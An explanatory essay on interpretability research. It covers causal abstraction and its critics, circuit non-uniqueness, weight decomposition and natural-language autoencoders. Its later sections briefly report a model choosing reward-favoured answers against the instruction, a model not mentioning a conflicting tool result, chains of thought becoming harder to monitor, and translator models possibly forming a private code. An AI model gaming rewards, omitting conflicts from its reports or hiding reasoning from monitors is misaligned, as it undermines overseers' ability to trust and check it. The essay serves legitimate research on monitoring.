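Suppose a small network has memorised the answers to four versions of the Sally story. The sandwich starts on the table or under the couch, Anne moves it to the other place, and Sally either sees the move or doesn't. A middle layer represents each story as a point on a plane, and the four points lie along a line at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. Later layers give the answer that goes with whichever of these points is nearest to the middle layer's output.

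| Position | Sandwich starts | Sally sees the move | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | On the table | No | Table |
| 2 | On the table | Yes | Couch |
| 3 | Under the couch | No | Couch |
| 4 | Under the couch | Yes | Table |

One researcher proposes that this layer holds two variables, the starting place and whether Sally saw the move, and that the network computes her belief later. The researcher's map relabels position 1 as "table, not seen", position 2 as "table, seen", and so on. Replacing only the second variable in story 1 (the base) with its value from story 4 (the source) gives "table, seen". The map converts this back to position 2, and the network answers "couch", as the algorithm predicts. The network's answer matches the prediction for every other swap too, so the algorithm scores 100%.

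Another researcher proposes that the network has already computed Sally's belief by this layer. Their map relabels positions 1 and 4 as "believes table" and positions 2 and 3 as "believes couch", and adds a label to distinguish the two stories in each pair. This algorithm also scores 100%. The two accounts differ on what the network has computed, and neither shows that the network only memorised four answers.

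The theorem covers far more than this case. When an intervention requires a combination of labels that no real input produces, the map can assign that combination to any unused state that leads to the required answer. The main conditions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different states, that every answer is reachable from some state in each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues think these conditions are reasonable for language models. The proof shows only that a perfect map exists, and finding it could require complete knowledge of the network.

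### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

To see whether such maps can be found in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search with more powerful maps. They replaced the usual rotation with a small neural network that can run backwards, which let them convert modified variables back into a state.

One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. They searched for this variable in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learned the task, but the search found a perfect match in untrained models with random weights at every size.

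An untrained model can't name the right person, but its internal state still differs from one sentence to the next. A powerful map could do the task itself by working out the structure of the sentence from that state and choosing a replacement state that makes the later layers output the right name. The map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training sentences, which suggests it had memorised how to produce particular names.

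The other main task was a version of the puzzle about two matching pairs. With rotations, the variables for whether each pair matched were easy to find in the early layers of a small trained network and much harder in the third. With the more powerful maps, they were easy to find in every layer, so a claim about where a network stores a variable can depend on the map. In an untrained network, the most complex map scored over 80%. In practice, though, the maps can't yet make every algorithm fit. One algorithm, which stores a copy of the first item, stayed near 50% with every map tested, probably because even the complex maps were too small to fit it.

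### Is there only one correct explanation?

Limiting the map does not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation of a given type. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is.

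They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the task on their own. They found 85, and could interpret each one as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one. Preferring the simplest interpretation didn't single one out either.

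Real language models are too large for researchers to list every possible circuit. To examine whether circuits are unique in pretrained models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a small group of neurons. It also cites earlier work that found structurally different circuits for the same task, all sparse and faithful to the model.

Having several explanations is not always a problem. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, named after Lagrange and Hamilton, that describe the world differently but predict the same results. Some of the 85 circuits may also be real alternatives, meaning the network could lose one and still work. Having two explanations becomes a problem when both fit every experiment so far but predict different results for an important one not yet run. For example, if a layer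 records what Sally saw, a researcher should be able to change that record without changing the starting place, but if the layer holds only her belief, there is no such record to change.

### Which results survive the objection?

The simplest reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the Sally example, no rotation makes the first algorithm fit perfectly. The layer contains only the position along the line, so any swap that changes whether Sally saw the move also transfers some information about where the sandwich started. The second algorithm still fits, but only trivially, because copying the whole position also copies the answer.

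Whether models store variables linearly is an empirical question. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a variable in a pretrained large language model that affects its behaviour and has a non-linear form, although small recurrent networks do contain some. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* collects evidence of curved shapes, such as a loop for the days of the week and a smooth curve for historical years. A loop lies in a plane, so a rotation can isolate it. But pushing a state in a straight line from Monday towards Thursday takes it off the loop, possibly into a state the model never uses.

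Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the sentence task because the linear score rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, but they admit they can't justify this preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even a rotation may add something the model lacks.

Other safeguards don't depend on how models store information. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the score comes from the search itself. Using random directions gives a similar baseline. Testing on new names or new kinds of story shows whether the map has memorised its examples. Removing the directions from ordinary runs, as Steele, Wen and Han did with their routers, tests whether the model's ability depends on them. An untrained network would fail this test because it doesn't have the ability in the first place.

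A surprising prediction is good evidence only if nobody trained the map to produce it. Distributed alignment search trains its directions to produce the predicted answer, but the coffee-and-tea swap copied a whole vector, so there was no map to train. Sutter and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't apply to the central evidence for the lookback account. It is a stronger objection to findings about small sets of learned directions, which need the other safeguards.

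These safeguards can rule out particular rival explanations, but they cannot show that only one explanation is possible. An intervention supports an explanation to the extent that plausible rivals predicted a different result.

### Is the behaviour more than the sum of its parts?

Some critics of mechanistic interpretability object more broadly that the interesting behaviour of large models is emergent. They often compare it to water, which flows and splashes although a single molecule does neither. A simulation of every molecule could reproduce a splash, but predicting a different splash would require running the whole simulation again, and studying a few molecules closely would be no substitute. Similarly, someone might understand many attention heads and features individually and still be unable to predict what the model will do.

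Many of the critics would like researchers to study models at several levels at once, including how they behave in open-ended conversation, and to connect the results as neuroscientists and psychologists do when they study memory. The critics don't necessarily want to give up low-level research.

A language model's weights and the text so far determine the probability of every possible next token, so the model's behaviour isn't "emergent" if that means that its parts don't determine it.

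It could also mean that the parts determine the behaviour, but nobody can predict that behaviour without running the model. There are two counterexamples. In belief tracking in short stories, a five-step algorithm was enough to predict the answer "beer", and in the retrieval of facts from lists of twenty, a mixture of three mechanisms closely matched a model's probabilities. The claim may still be true of reflection. To measure how much one sentence mattered, Bogdan and colleagues had to rerun the model 100 times from that point, and nobody has a shortcut for predicting where in a long chain of thought a model will backtrack.

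On a third reading, there are shortcuts, but only in higher-level terms. For example, engineers predict how water flows from its pressure, density and viscosity, without following any molecules. The lookback account also uses higher-level terms, such as "second drink", which is not the name of a neuron or an attention head. The account is still a mechanistic explanation, because researchers located the vectors that carry this information and showed what happens when they change.

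Higher-level terms would be a problem for mechanistic explanation only if they predicted behaviour but matched nothing inside the model. For example, calling a model "cautious" might predict when it would double-check its work, even though no internal state or combination of states corresponded to caution. Failing to find a single feature for reasoning doesn't show that reasoning matches nothing inside the model, since the mechanism could involve several states.

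### The search for better parts

Another response to these difficulties is that researchers have been dividing models into the wrong parts. Sparse autoencoders divide up a model's activity, but the weights do the computing. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore divide up the weights. Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

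W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes one direction to its output, u. If the input has no component along v, the piece outputs nothing. Δ is what the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small. Training is also designed to minimize the number of pieces needed for any given input.

Even if removing all the apparently unnecessary pieces of a model together leaves its output unchanged, some of them may still be necessary. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a value and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone would change the value. Braun and colleagues require the output to stay nearly the same whichever combination of the apparently unnecessary pieces is removed, fully or partly. There are too many combinations to try, so during training they search for the ones that change the output most.

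They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Some of the pieces they found in the attention layers were spread across several heads, which could help explain why studying one head at a time is often unsatisfying. They also used the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons. This is a stricter test of understanding than using a steering vector, because the researcher has to know which weights to change. But the model is about a thousandth the size of the main model in the lookback study, and we don't yet know whether the method can find the parts behind belief tracking or reflection.

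Other researchers think the obvious parts, individual neurons, were good enough all along. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks this neuron detects V-shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative responses, counted separately) have one main function.

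Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that this uses too loose a definition of a single meaning. He also worries, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that even if we can read every neuron, a combination of them might do something we didn't foresee. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a harmful plan when it is active together with one for socks. This is the emergence objection again, and a list of what each neuron means doesn't answer it.

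More systematic evidence also favours neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in feed-forward blocks describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods can. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. If these results hold up, researchers may no longer need to choose how many features a model has, but they would still have to work out how the neurons combine into a procedure.

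### Giving up on the complete account

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott questioned whether a full account of a model's mechanisms is a sensible goal. They argued that a system as complex as a large language model is unlikely to reduce to a few mechanisms that a person could follow. They recommended starting from higher-level patterns in a model's activity and working down only where necessary.

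In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would work directly on problems that matter for AI safety. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, smaller problems with measurable results that stand in for the real ones. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and develops new ones only if those fail. By this standard, a steering vector that makes a model reflect less without reducing its accuracy is a success, even if nobody knows what normally causes the model to reflect.

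Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. For years its main aim was to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitoring but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

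One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If models do more of their work internally, we learn less from what they write, and tools for reading their internal activity become more important.

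The changes in direction show what these teams expect to be useful, but they aren't evidence that mechanisms don't exist. A team might give up on explaining a whole model and still accept the explanation of how it tracks beliefs in a simple story.

### Translating activity into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a translation tool that uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single internal vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recreate the vector. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a good reconstruction and improves the reconstructor at the same time. The quality of the reconstruction is

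share recovered = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance from the mean vector)

The share would be 0 if the reconstructor always output the mean vector and 1 if its reconstruction were perfect. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in place of a list of features. Text can express relations that a list can't, such as the difference between "Sally believes it is on the table" and "it is on the table". However, the score doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so two unconstrained copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the text or translating it into French, which made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

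The descriptions still contain many false details. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more often right than specific claims, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

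A researcher can also edit a description and use it to intervene on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 usually completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the model's activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's activity at that point. The intervention worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

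The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment rules out this explanation. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number in a prompt that also showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a random vector. The edit did not mention the answer, so the description probably contained something about the reward that influenced Claude's choice.

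These descriptions mostly cover what a state represents, which is only part of an explanation at Marr's algorithmic level. They can suggest how the model uses that information, but other methods have to confirm it. For instance, Claude used a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum that equals 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. The researchers checked this by tracing the influence of individual features on the answer. They found that Claude had computed the answer in advance and attended more to this earlier result than to the tool's.

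The problem that Sutter and colleagues raised also applies to text translation. The verbaliser is a full language model, which is a far more powerful map than a rotation. If a vector records only that Sally was out of the room when Anne moved the sandwich, the verbaliser could infer that Sally has a false belief and describe that belief as if the vector contained it. A good reconstruction wouldn't rule this out, because a correct inference from the vector's contents can also help the reconstructor.

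The lookback results offer a test for this. In the middle layers of Llama-3-70B, the final token seems to carry the position of the correct drink, and only later the drink itself. A translator trained on the middle layers should therefore write something like "the second drink mentioned". If it wrote "coffee", it would be reporting either its own inference or information that the model was not yet using to answer.
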